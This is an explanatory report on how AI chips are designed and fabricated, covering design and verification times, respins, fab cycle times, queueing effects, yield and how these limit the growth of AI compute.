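# The hardware manufacturing cycle, economic growth and the expansion of AI compute

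## How AI chips are made and why timing matters

The hardware manufacturing cycle is the sequence of work that turns an idea for a computer chip into machines running in a data centre. It includes designing the chip, manufacturing it on discs of silicon, attaching memory, testing and installing it, and building the factories where most of this work happens. Artificial intelligence depends on the cycle because developers train and run their models on AI chips, which are processors specialised for doing huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The research group Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers up to late 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leaders of most major AI companies have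 publicly said they want more chips than they can get.

Even a buyer with unlimited funds cannot close that gap quickly, because they must wait for a factory to process the wafers and, if the factories are full, for someone to build another.

### From specification to data centre

A chip begins as a list of requirements, such as how fast it must calculate and how much it may cost. Engineers at Nvidia or Google decide the circuit's structure, write a detailed model of its logic, and use specialised software to turn that model into a physical layout. They simulate and check the design as they go. Google shares the work with the chip company Broadcom. In an April 2026 filing, Broadcom announced a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of Google's TPU chips.

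Designers lay out a chip for one particular manufacturing process. The factory gives them a design kit for that process, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Processes come in generations with names such as 5 nm and 3 nm, which are now trade labels and do not measure anything on the chip. Because the layout is specific to one process, designers choose a generation early, and the product's timetable then depends on the factory's.

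Design ends at tape-out, when the designers send their finished files to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Nvidia owns no fabs and relies on foundries, companies that run fabs for other firms' designs. Its main foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Mask makers first turn the files into photomasks, which work like stencils. The fab then coats each wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines ultraviolet light through a mask, develops the film, and etches away the material left uncovered. It repeats this layer by layer over hundreds of steps, forming the transistors first and then the metal wiring above them. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

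Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, meanwhile make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The finished wafer is cut into separate chips, which are tested. TSMC then packages the good ones with the HBM in a dense unit, using a technique it calls CoWoS. The packaged chip goes through final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages. Contract manufacturers then build the boards and servers; NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet. Finally, the data centre's operator installs the servers in racks and connects them to power, cooling and a network. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load.

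Few firms carry out each of these steps. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that only one firm supplies leading-edge lithography machines, one does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and three make essentially all of the HBM. A finished product needs every part, so output grows only as fast as the slowest step allows, and that step can change. Epoch AI judged HBM to be perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. The following April, an analyst told TSMC's management that the company's customers blamed wafer supply for the shortage.

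### Four clocks

People who ask how long chips take may have any of four different lengths of time in mind.

| Clock | Runs from | Runs to | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design time | Specification | Tape-out | A year or more |
| Fabrication time | Blank wafer | Finished circuits | Months |
| New capacity | Start of work on a fab | Full output | Three to five years |
| Process generations | Volume production of one generation | Volume production of the next | About three years |

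The third figure comes from TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, who said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that building a fab takes two to three years and ramping up to full production takes another one to two. The fourth follows from TSMC's production dates. Its 3 nm process entered volume production in late 2022 and its 2 nm process in late 2025, and the next full generation, A14, is due in 2028.

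Three months later, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new technology such as A14, building the capacity for it and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. TSMC works on several generations at once, so a new one still arrives about every three years. A14, for example, was already in development when 2 nm went into production.

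Capacity for a process generation can also keep growing for years after the generation arrives. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a generation once it had reached its target. Demand for AI chips has changed that, and the company is now building new fabs for 3 nm, a process that was more than three years old by 2026. The first should start volume production in 2027 and the one in Japan in 2028. A new generation starts small. The 2 nm process brought in 3 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third, when 3 nm brought in 33 percent, according to the Chinese news report *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026). Most of the computing power that reaches customers in a given year therefore comes from processes that are already a few years old.

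TSMC can add some output sooner than it can build new fabs, by converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work and getting more wafers from its existing fabs. It can also speed up a project that is already well advanced. Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a report on the company's October call, writes that TSMC has moved volume production at its second Arizona fab up to the third quarter of 2027, from an earlier target of the second half of that year. That change saves a matter of months and came after construction had finished.

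Fabrication time is the shortest of the four and the easiest to mistake for the total. A wafer may spend only months in the fab, but getting from a first tape-out to volume sales takes longer. TSMC received a customer's tape-out for one compact variant of its 3 nm process in 2025 and expected volume production in 2026, even though the underlying process was already running at scale.

### Latency and throughput

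Latency is the time one item takes to pass through a process, and throughput is the number of items that come out in a given period. A process can have both long latency and high throughput. In an oil pipeline, for example, a barrel may take weeks to arrive while thousands of others flow out every hour.

Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month and each wafer takes four months to finish. Once the line is full, the fab finishes 10,000 wafers a month and has 40,000 in progress. (Work in progress equals throughput times latency, a relation known as Little's law.) If engineers cut the time to two months without changing the number of wafers started, work in progress falls to 20,000. The other 20,000 wafers come out early, but this gain happens only once, and the fab then goes back to finishing 10,000 a month. To raise monthly chip output permanently, its owner needs more machines, faster machines,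 or a better yield, which is the share of chips that work well enough to sell.

Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* dataset. That is nearly 9,000 a day, each begun months earlier. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent from the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, because a shift towards more powerful models raised the average computing power per chip by about a fifth. (One H100-equivalent is the peak arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.) Growth in AI compute thus comes from both more chips and better chips, which arrive on different timescales.

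The same reasoning explains how a company can sell a new product every year when each one takes several years to develop. If a chip needs three years from first idea to sale, three teams that start a year apart will together deliver one chip a year. Nvidia aims to complete new computing systems for data centres each year, and it often ships the old and new architectures at the same time. Release dates alone therefore don't show how long design takes. Google deployed its second TPU 27 months after its first, and the next two at 15-month intervals. IAPS cites these gaps as a hint of how long design takes but warns that the projects may have overlapped or had pauses between them.

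A long pipeline can carry a large and regular flow, and builders with perfect foresight would simply start earlier, so its length matters mostly when plans turn out wrong. Designers fix a chip's features before they know what kinds of AI model it will run. Buyers also have to commit early. NVIDIA has experienced lead times of more than 12 months, and it places orders that it cannot cancel. It runs short if it orders too little and has to write down stock if it orders too much. Foundries face the same problem over a longer period, because the fabs that open in 2028 are based on forecasts from 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, TSMC was expanding fast and its customers were still raising their requests. Wei said the gap between supply and demand remained large, and could not say whether it would widen or narrow.

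### Moore's law, quality-adjusted price and total factor productivity

Three terms from engineering and economics recur in measurements of what the cycle delivers. The oldest is Moore's law, which originally described the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued from cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the expense of the silicon and its package, so each component becomes cheaper. Beyond some number, though, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component in 1965 was lowest at 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to *1965*, the Computer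 History Museum's short history of the prediction.

People now use "Moore's law" loosely for any steady improvement in computing, including speed and price, which causes confusion because these quantities no longer move together. TSMC expects its A14 process to fit close to 20 percent more transistors onto a given area than its 2 nm process does. Doubling every two years would have more than doubled the count over the same interval. (Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, which can also rise if the chip gets larger.) AI chips still improve much faster than transistor density from one generation to the next, partly because of better architectures and partly because designers have moved to less precise arithmetic, which is quicker.

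A quality-adjusted price corrects for such improvement. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), an increase of about 500 percent. But by Epoch AI's figures, the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so the price of a fixed amount of computation fell about 94 percent. The chip price alone would show steep inflation, even though the product was getting much cheaper to use. The quality-adjusted price is also imperfect, because it depends on which chips one compares and what one counts as quality. Epoch AI's broader trend is a doubling of performance per dollar every two and a half years, which gives a factor of about five over six years, well short of seventeen.

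Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs taken together. Economists usually estimate its growth as a remainder. Imagine an economy whose output grows by 3 percent in a year while its capital (machines, buildings, software) grows by 3 percent and its hours of work by 1.5 percent. Capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds, so economists weight their growth accordingly:

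TFP growth = 3 − (⅓ × 3) − (⅔ × 1.5) = 1 percent.

Extra capital and labour account for two points of growth. The remaining point is TFP, which covers better technology, better organisation and any measurement errors. Cheaper chips can add to growth through either TFP or capital. A chipmaker that gets more computing power out of the same inputs raises TFP. A bank that buys more computers because they have become cheaper adds to its capital, and that part of the gain does not appear in the bank's TFP.

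### The two claims

The first claim about the hardware manufacturing cycle is that it limits the growth of AI compute. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If the claim is right, it would have grown faster had fabs and machines taken less time to build and chips less time to design. The weaker version of the claim is that delays only postpone the same growth by a year or two, and the stronger version is that they lower the growth rate. Any limit could also have other causes. Nvidia lists data centre space, energy and its customers' access to capital among the things that could hold back its sales, and a shortage of any of these would limit growth even if chips could be made instantly.

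The second claim is that progress in semiconductors has been a foundation of modern economic growth. The argument is that each chip generation lowers the quality-adjusted price of computing, so firms buy more of it and their workers produce more. Chips may also be what economists call a general purpose technology, one that spreads across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts inventions in the industries that use it. If so, part of their effect is in products and methods outside electronics. Any step in this argument could be weak. For example, prices may have fallen by less than the indexes show, or firms may have gained little from the computers they bought. "Foundation" could also mean either that chips account for a measurable share of growth in certain decades or that the growth would not have happened without them, which is far harder to establish.

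## Designing a chip

An advanced chip typically takes 18 to 24 months to reach tape-out, and often longer, as Schwiger (2026) reports in *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. Engineers spend nearly all of that time writing, checking and rearranging descriptions of a circuit, so design depends more on people and software than any other stage of the hardware manufacturing cycle. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) estimate in *The EDA Primer* that chip complexity grows by roughly 50 percent a year and designers' productivity by only about 20 percent. At those rates, the work needed to design a new chip rises by 25 percent a year (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25), so a company needs more engineers or better tools to keep its design time from growing.

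### From requirements to tape-out

Companies seldom publish times for single steps, and the steps overlap, so the entries below without a number are only orders of magnitude.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Rough time | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Targets for speed, power, cost and release date | Block diagram with an area budget for each block | Months | Features added late |
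| Logic description | Block diagram | Code for the chip's logic | Months | Fitting reused and licensed blocks together |
| Verification | Code and specification | Tested code, which managers then freeze | About half of project time | The last, rarest test cases |
| Physical layout | Frozen code and the foundry's design kit | Position of every gate and wire | Months | Signals that would arrive too late |
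| Sign-off and tape-out | Layout | Approved file for the mask maker | Weeks | Rule violations found late |
| First silicon | Approved file | First working or faulty chips | 8 to 12 weeks, plus packaging | Queues in the fab |
| Debugging | First chips | List of faults and fixes | Weeks to months | Faults that are hard to reproduce |
| Respin | Corrected design | New chips | Months | New masks and another pass through the fab |

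Engineers write the logic as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what each part of the chip does in each clock cycle. Usually only 20 to 30 percent of the code is new. They reuse or license the rest, including blocks such as memory controllers, because a proven block costs far less than a new one.

Verification means checking that the code does what the specification requires. It takes an average of 49 percent of project time, according to a 2026 survey by Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group. Engineers simulate the design, feed it millions of random but legal inputs, and compare the results with a reference model. For small, critical blocks they can prove mathematically that a property always holds, but the proof software cannot handle large blocks that process wide streams of data. About 90 percent of test cases finish quickly, Wong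 and colleagues write, and the rest can take weeks of specially written tests.

Designs are hard to test fully before manufacture because emulation and simulation run much more slowly than a finished chip. A chip running at 2 GHz goes through a trillion clock cycles in about eight minutes. Emulators, which are large arrays of reprogrammable chips that imitate the design, run at around 50 MHz and would need five and a half hours. Software simulation is a thousand times slower than emulation and would need more than seven months. Emulators are improving, and Siemens (2026) reports that Nvidia's teams can now run trillions of cycles in days before they have any silicon. A chip in use runs that many cycles within an hour or so, which is why some faults first appear after manufacture.

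Once managers freeze the RTL, software converts it into a network of logic gates, and engineers use more software to place the gates and route the wires between them. If a signal would arrive too late, they move or resize gates and try again, and sometimes they have to change the RTL. Layout may also have to wait for the foundry, because the design kit for a new process arrives in stages and engineers need the final version for production chips. Intel shared version 0.5 of the kit for its 18A process with lead customers in March 2023 and released version 1.0 in July 2024. Its own first 18A processors came out in January 2026.

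At sign-off, engineers check the layout against the foundry's rules, which can fill more than 1,000 pages, and confirm that the chip will work at the extremes of temperature and voltage. Fixes are expensive by this point because each one sends part of the design back through earlier checks. They cost far more after tape-out, since a set of masks for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars.

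### First silicon and respins

The first chips, labelled A0, typically come back 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out, or several weeks sooner if the designer pays for priority. Ordinary production wafers spend three to four months in the fab. Engineers put the A0 chips on test boards and run the firmware they developed on emulators. They can work around some faults by changing the firmware, but the others need a respin.

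How long a respin takes depends on where the fault is. Designers scatter spare gates across a chip, and if they can fix a fault by rewiring, they need new masks only for some of the metal layers. The revision is then labelled A1 instead of A0. If the fab has held back some half-finished wafers that need only their metal layers, this saves weeks. A deeper fault means that the design goes through verification and layout again and usually needs a complete mask set, and the revision is labelled B0. Intel's long-delayed Sapphire Rapids processor reached revision E5.

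Very few chips go into production without a respin. In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, which covered 320 people working on chips of this kind, only 5 percent reported success with first silicon. The figure had been around 30 percent for many years, then fell to 24 percent in the edition before 2024 and 14.4 percent in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that about two thirds of projects were historically behind schedule, and 75 percent were in the 2024 survey. Most were still behind schedule in 2026.

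The long decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Siemens began recruiting respondents through a different channel in 2024. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against exact comparisons with earlier years. The new channel does not affect the fall from 14 to 5 percent, although 5 percent of 320 people is only about 16.

Errors in the logic remain a major reason for respins. Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys, discussing the 2024 results, attributed 70 percent of respins to design errors caused by changes in the specification. Harry Foster, who wrote the Siemens study, argues in the company's blog post *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that no single cause explains the decline in first-silicon success, because firmware, power, timing and security now contribute too. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals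 from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can fail even after engineers have verified every block, because blocks, firmware and real workloads can interact in ways that nobody wrote down. First-silicon success has fallen especially steeply among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. These include the big cloud companies, which design many of the new AI chips.

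Some of the 95 percent of projects that fall outside the 5 percent success rate may have gone to plan, since some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Real silicon exposes faults much faster than simulation does, so a team with enough money may reasonably tape out early and expect a respin.

Nvidia's Blackwell GPU needed a fairly mild correction. In May 2024 chief executive Jensen Huang told investors that production shipments would start that quarter and ramp up in the next, which ran roughly from August to October. In August Nvidia disclosed that it had changed a Blackwell mask to improve yield and now expected the ramp to begin in the quarter from November to January. Huang later said that the chip worked but that a design flaw, which he called entirely Nvidia's fault, had kept the yield low. Nvidia avoided the slowest kind of respin because it did not have to change what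 the chip did, but the ramp still slipped by about three months. It then recovered quickly, selling $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter when the ramp began.

### A new chip every year

On the same call in May 2024, Huang said that Nvidia was now on a one-year rhythm. It had previously released a new data-centre architecture about every two years. Nvidia sped up by overlapping its projects rather than by halving the time each one takes.

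Nvidia had already used staggered design teams in the late 1990s, according to Tae Kim's *The Nvidia Way* (2024). It needed about 18 months to develop a graphics chip, but computer makers chose new ones every six months. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, organised three teams so that one always had a new chip ready.

The dates for Rubin, the architecture after Blackwell, show a similar overlap. In August 2025, when Blackwell was still Nvidia's main product, the company's finance chief told analysts that Rubin's chips were in the fab and that volume production would follow the next year (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the tape-out of the complete Rubin package to October 2025 and write that systems were just starting to ship in late August 2026. So about ten months passed between the end of design and the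 first deliveries. If design took the usual 18 to 24 months, the whole project lasted 28 to 34 months, and a company that releases one such chip a year must have between two and three in progress at any time. Nvidia reduces the work by making some releases upgrades of earlier chips, as it did in 2025 with Blackwell Ultra, a reworked Blackwell.

Overlap requires extra engineers and also makes it harder to apply lessons from one generation to the next. By the time the first chips of one generation reach the laboratory, the design of the next is well advanced, so some of what engineers learn from those chips can only help the generation after that.

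### Jalapeño

In June 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. They took it from initial design to manufacturing tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI (2026) believes is the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced custom chip.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the design team |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL, nine months before tape-out |
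| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| June 2026 | OpenAI shows working samples |
| August 2026 | A revised version, B0, is in the fab |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| 2027 | Planned volume production, mostly late in the year |

The nine months start with the first RTL and exclude architecture work, according to a talk by OpenAI's engineers at the Hot Chips conference in August, reported in ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Their timeline put the architecture concept in late 2024. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. The usual 18 to 24 months includes architecture work, so the comparable figure for OpenAI's chip is roughly 12 to 16 months, which is still fast, especially for a company's first chip.

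The figure also leaves out everything after tape-out. A summary line in OpenAI's announcement gives nine months "from design to production", but the company had only engineering samples at the time. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) states that OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in late August. OpenAI expects real volume in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), and Shan and colleagues report that most of the output is scheduled for the end of that year. The project will then have lasted more than three years, so the nine months cover less than a quarter of it. Jalapeño has also already had a respin. The new version, B0, takes longer to arrive but delivers about 25 percent more performance per watt than A0.

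OpenAI credits the speed to close work between its software and hardware engineers, Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon, and its own AI models, which accelerated parts of the design. OpenAI has not said how many months each contributed. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that how much the models shortened the timeline "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. Broadcom may also have contributed a lot, since it had spent years on custom chips for Google and others. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* argues that few companies had access to such mature packaging and networking technology. A company without such a partner would probably need longer even with the same models.

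### What AI tools save

Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's figures that AI assistance reduced the area of the Jalapeño chip's matrix engine by 10 percent and that of its vector units by 8 percent. Smaller circuits leave room for more computing power on the same silicon. The published evidence on time saved consists of descriptions, not measurements. OpenAI writes that AI helped its engineers explore implementations and shortened the loop of designing, measuring and verifying. Its hardware chief, Richard Ho, has described hundreds of agents that work through verification and timing problems overnight, read the logs, and adjust the design tools' settings. According to ServeTheHome, the team could make major changes right up to the day it froze the RTL. This suggests that the team used some of the time it saved to improve the chip.

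Researchers have long argued over AlphaChip, Google's method for placing a chip's large blocks, mostly memories, during layout. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, 2021) treated placement as a game. A neural network places one block at a time and receives a score at the end, based mainly on estimated wire length and congestion. The network trains on other chips before starting on a new one. The paper reported layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts, who could take months. Google used the method on its TPUs.

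Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilding the parts that Google had not released. They found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a much older search technique, usually did better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher then at Synopsys, published a broader critique of the original paper's methods and evidence. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the practice stage, used far less computing power and stopped training too early. *Nature* kept the paper and published an addendum to it in 2024.

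The reply is a serious one, because a test without practice cannot fairly measure a method that learns from practice. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is also good evidence that it is useful at Google. It is harder to tell whether AlphaChip beats the best commercial tools, since Google's strongest results come from confidential TPU designs that outsiders cannot test. Neither side has measured how much sooner a TPU reached tape-out because of AlphaChip. Cutting placement from weeks to six hours brings tape-out forward only if the rest of the project was waiting for the placement.

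Engineers use language models for earlier steps, mainly RTL and its verification. In mid-2025 the models were still weak at both. Nathaniel Pinckney and colleagues at Nvidia tested models on 783 tasks in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), and the best model wrote correct code on the first attempt no more than 34 percent of the time. Agents did particularly badly at verification and at reusing existing code. Those models are long out of date, and by 2026 engineers were using AI routinely. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of 604 participants said they used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, mostly to find the causes of faults and to write tests. The benefits they reported most often were better productivity and faster debugging. The survey's definition of AI included older machine-learning methods.

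Only 9 percent, however, described AI as broadly integrated across the verification flow. Although AI saves engineers time on tasks, the same survey found that most projects across the industry were still late and almost all needed a respin. AI may have kept these results from being worse, since chips are also getting more complex.

Part of the gap follows from simple arithmetic. A chip might need 24 months of design and another ten from tape-out to first deliveries, as Rubin did. Verification, the largest design task, takes about half of the design time. If AI halved the verification time and no other work held the project up, design would take 18 months and the whole project 28 instead of 34, a reduction of about 18 percent.

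## Fabricating wafers: why it takes months and how output improves

A production wafer spends most of its three to four months in a leading-edge fab waiting for machines. Fab managers could cut the wait by starting fewer wafers, but they would then have fewer chips to sell. They can get more working chips from the same wafers by raising the yield, which improves as engineers gain experience with a process. Early in the life of a process, these yield gains add a great deal of output without new machines.

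### One layer at a time

Each layer begins with a clean wafer. A deposition machine covers it with a thin film, such as an insulator or a metal. A lithography scanner then prints the layer's pattern in photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. In the layers that form the transistors, a machine may instead shoot charged atoms into the bare silicon to change how it conducts. Other machines strip off the remaining resist, heat the wafer to repair its crystal structure, polish it flat and measure the result before the next layer begins.

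The steps vary from one pass through the loop to the next. Wiring layers, for example, need no implanted atoms, but each takes at least two masks, one for the wires and one for the vertical connections to the layer below. Intel's 14 nm process had 13 wiring layers, so the wiring alone required at least 26 masks.

In 1975 the MOS 6502, a popular early microprocessor, needed seven masks and about 50 steps. The research firm SemiAnalysis says leading-edge chips have more than 60 lithography layers, each with its own mask. Making the wafer can take up to 1,400 steps, according to Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) figures quoted by the engineering website EmbeddedRelated.

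The number of layers rose especially fast in the 2010s, when the patterns became too fine for the scanners then in use. Fabs split a dense pattern between two or more masks and printed the parts one after another. Two full passes roughly double the time a layer takes. The 2017 *Semiconductor Engineering* article *Battling Fab Cycle Times* projected 80 to 85 mask layers at 7 nm and perhaps 100 at 5 nm if fabs kept splitting patterns. EUV machines can print many of these patterns in one exposure. Michael Lercel of ASML told the magazine that the machines could save at least a month at 7 nm.

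Making the masks also takes time. In an industry survey from those years, mask shops took an average of about seven days to make a 28 nm mask, 13 days for a 16 or 20 nm mask and nine days for a 14 nm mask. A fab can start work once it has the masks for the first layers.

### Adding up the days

The industry measures fabrication time in days per mask layer. Robert Leachman, a professor of industrial engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that fabs took 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average and that the best took 0.8. At those average rates, a leading-edge chip with about 70 layers would need 70 to 105 days. Most other published figures are higher. The table combines Leachman's figures with some that EmbeddedRelated collected, and gives the fabrication time for 70 layers at each rate.

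| Fabs and period | Days per layer | Days for 70 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Five fabs using 200 mm wafers, 1999–2000 | 1.4–2.8 | 98–196 |
| Average fab using 300 mm wafers, 2010 | 2.5 | 175 |
| Best fab using 300 mm wafers, 2010 | 1.3 | 91 |
| Average fab, 2017 | 1–1.5 | 70–105 |
| Best fabs, 2017 | 0.8 | 56 |
| Typical range, 2019 | 1.5–2 | 105–140 |

In 2021 the SIA put total fabrication time at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. The advanced range is 98 to 140 days, or 1.4 to 2 days per layer for a chip with 70 layers. The estimate of 70 to 105 days is therefore somewhat optimistic, and 100 to 140 days is at least as plausible. Fabs keep their current times secret, and all the public figures are several years old. Times also fall as a process matures.

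Fabs now process each layer much faster than they used to. The 6502 chip took two to eight weeks to make, or two to eight days for each of its seven layers. But the number of layers has since grown about tenfold, so total fabrication time has still risen. Leachman attributed this to the complexity of processes and products growing faster than the productivity of the machines.

### Why wafers wait

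The machines need little time for each wafer. By 2017 the fastest scanners could expose 275 wafers an hour, or one every 13 seconds. At that speed, exposing all 70 layers of a wafer would take about 15 minutes. Some other steps take hours, especially those in furnaces, but waiting is still the largest part of fabrication time.

Wafers wait partly because they move in groups. Each group, called a lot, usually has 25 wafers and travels through the fab in a sealed box. No wafer can leave a machine until the whole lot is done. In Leachman's example, a scanner needs one minute per wafer but keeps the lot for 45 minutes. Furnaces process several lots together, so the first to arrive may wait for the others.

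The rest of the waiting is mostly in queues. A bottling plant can avoid queues by running every machine at the same steady pace, but a fab cannot, because its machines handle different numbers of wafers at a time, break down, and stop for maintenance. Lots also return to the same types of machine dozens of times, so lots at many different stages of production may be waiting for the same scanner.

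The British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for such queues in 1961. For one machine, it is

waiting time ≈ u/(1 − u) × (a² + s²)/2 × t

Here t is the average time the machine needs for a lot, and u is its utilisation, the share of its capacity in use. The letter a measures how irregular the gaps between arriving lots are, and s measures how irregular processing times are, including breakdowns. Each is the standard deviation divided by the average. If lots arrive at regular intervals and always take equally long, both are zero and no lot waits. Queues get longer as a or s increases.

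The factor u/(1 − u) is 4 when utilisation is 80 percent, 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. It rises steeply because a busier machine has less spare capacity to clear a backlog. If a machine running at 80 percent utilisation breaks down for ten hours while lots keep arriving, eight hours of work pile up. The machine can clear them only with its spare 20 percent, which takes 40 hours. The same breakdown takes 90 hours to clear at 90 percent utilisation and 190 hours at 95 percent, and the next breakdown may well come before the queue has gone.

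### More chips or faster chips

By lengthening fabrication time, queues also increase the number of unfinished wafers in the fab (Little's law). The owner has paid for the silicon and the work done so far but cannot yet sell the wafers.

Kingman's formula and Little's law together show what a manager gains and loses by running a fab closer to full capacity. Suppose a fab can finish at most 40,000 wafers a month, each wafer needs 30 days of processing, excluding waiting time, all machines are equally busy, and the irregularity term (a² + s²)/2 is 0.2.

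| Utilisation | u/(1 − u) | Wafers finished per month | Fabrication time (days) | Wafers in process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 32,000 | 54 | 57,600 |
| 90% | 9 | 36,000 | 84 | 100,800 |
| 95% | 19 | 38,000 | 144 | 182,400 |

Raising utilisation from 80 to 90 percent adds 4,000 wafers a month, but each one takes 30 days longer. Going from 90 to 95 percent adds only 2,000 more and another 60 days. These are long-run averages, and at the highest utilisation the queues would take years to build up fully. Real fabs also shorten the delays by having several machines share a queue and by keeping spare capacity at cheaper machines. The general pattern still holds, though. Lercel said that a fab at very low utilisation can run at close to the pure processing time, and that queues lengthen as it fills.

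The X-factor is the ratio of fabrication time to pure processing time. FabTime, a newsletter on running fabs, describes the X-factor and days per layer as the two main measures for comparing fabs. The imaginary fab has an X-factor of 1.8 at 80 percent utilisation and 4.8 at 95 percent. A reader with experience of such calculations commented under the article *Battling Fab Cycle Times* that fabs often aim for an X-factor between 2 and 3.

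Fab owners have good reason to accept some waiting, because machines cost about the same whether they are busy or idle, and in a shortage every extra wafer has a buyer. A shortage of AI chips therefore pushes up both a fab's output and its fabrication times. The extra output continues every month, while customers with steady orders mainly face a one-off delay. Customers with new designs lose most, because they wait longer to learn whether the designs work.

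Nearly every fab moves some lots to the front of the queue at every machine. These priority lots, or "hot lots", often carry test wafers or the first wafers of a new product. How much they delay the other lots depends on how many there are. In the simplest queueing model of a machine at 90 percent utilisation, if 5 percent of lots have priority, the priority lots wait about a tenth as long as they would otherwise and the others wait about 5 percent longer. If half the lots have priority, the others wait 82 percent longer.

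Priority lots often use extra capacity, which the model leaves out. Operators may hold a machine idle for a priority lot that is about to arrive, or set the machine up specially for it. If this wastes 2 percent of the fab's capacity, utilisation rises from 90 to nearly 92 percent, and Kingman's factor rises from 9 to about 11, adding 25 percent to the average wait. For this reason, fabs offer only a few priority places at a time and charge extra for them.

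A chipmaker can also shorten the customer's wait by stopping some wafers partway and storing them. Pericom Semiconductor, which made small communication chips, told investors in 2013 that it could finish stored wafers in as little as five weeks. It kept others as complete but unpackaged chips, which it could turn into products in three weeks or less. Holding unfinished stock suits a firm that makes many products from one design and can sell them for years. It is riskier for AI chips, which become outdated quickly, and during a shortage chipmakers have little left over to store.

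### Yield

A finished wafer contains dozens or hundreds of dies, the pieces of silicon that become separate chips. Some don't work, perhaps because a speck of dust broke a wire or a film came out slightly too thick. SemiAnalysis notes that most machines in a leading-edge fab are accurate to within a handful of atoms, but small deviations in many steps can still add up to a failed chip. If each of 1,000 steps succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, only 37 percent of dies would get through every step without a failure. To reach 90 percent, each step would have to succeed 99.99 percent of the time.

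The simplest formula for yield assumes that fatal defects fall at random, like raindrops on paving stones. If there are D defects per square centimetre and a die has an area of A square centimetres, it gets A × D defects on average. The probability that it gets none is

yield = exp(−A × D)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 90 percent for a 1 cm² die but only 45 percent for an 8 cm² die, about the size of Nvidia's H100. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 of the larger dies, allowing for waste at the edge.

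| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8 cm² die | Good 8 cm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 44 |

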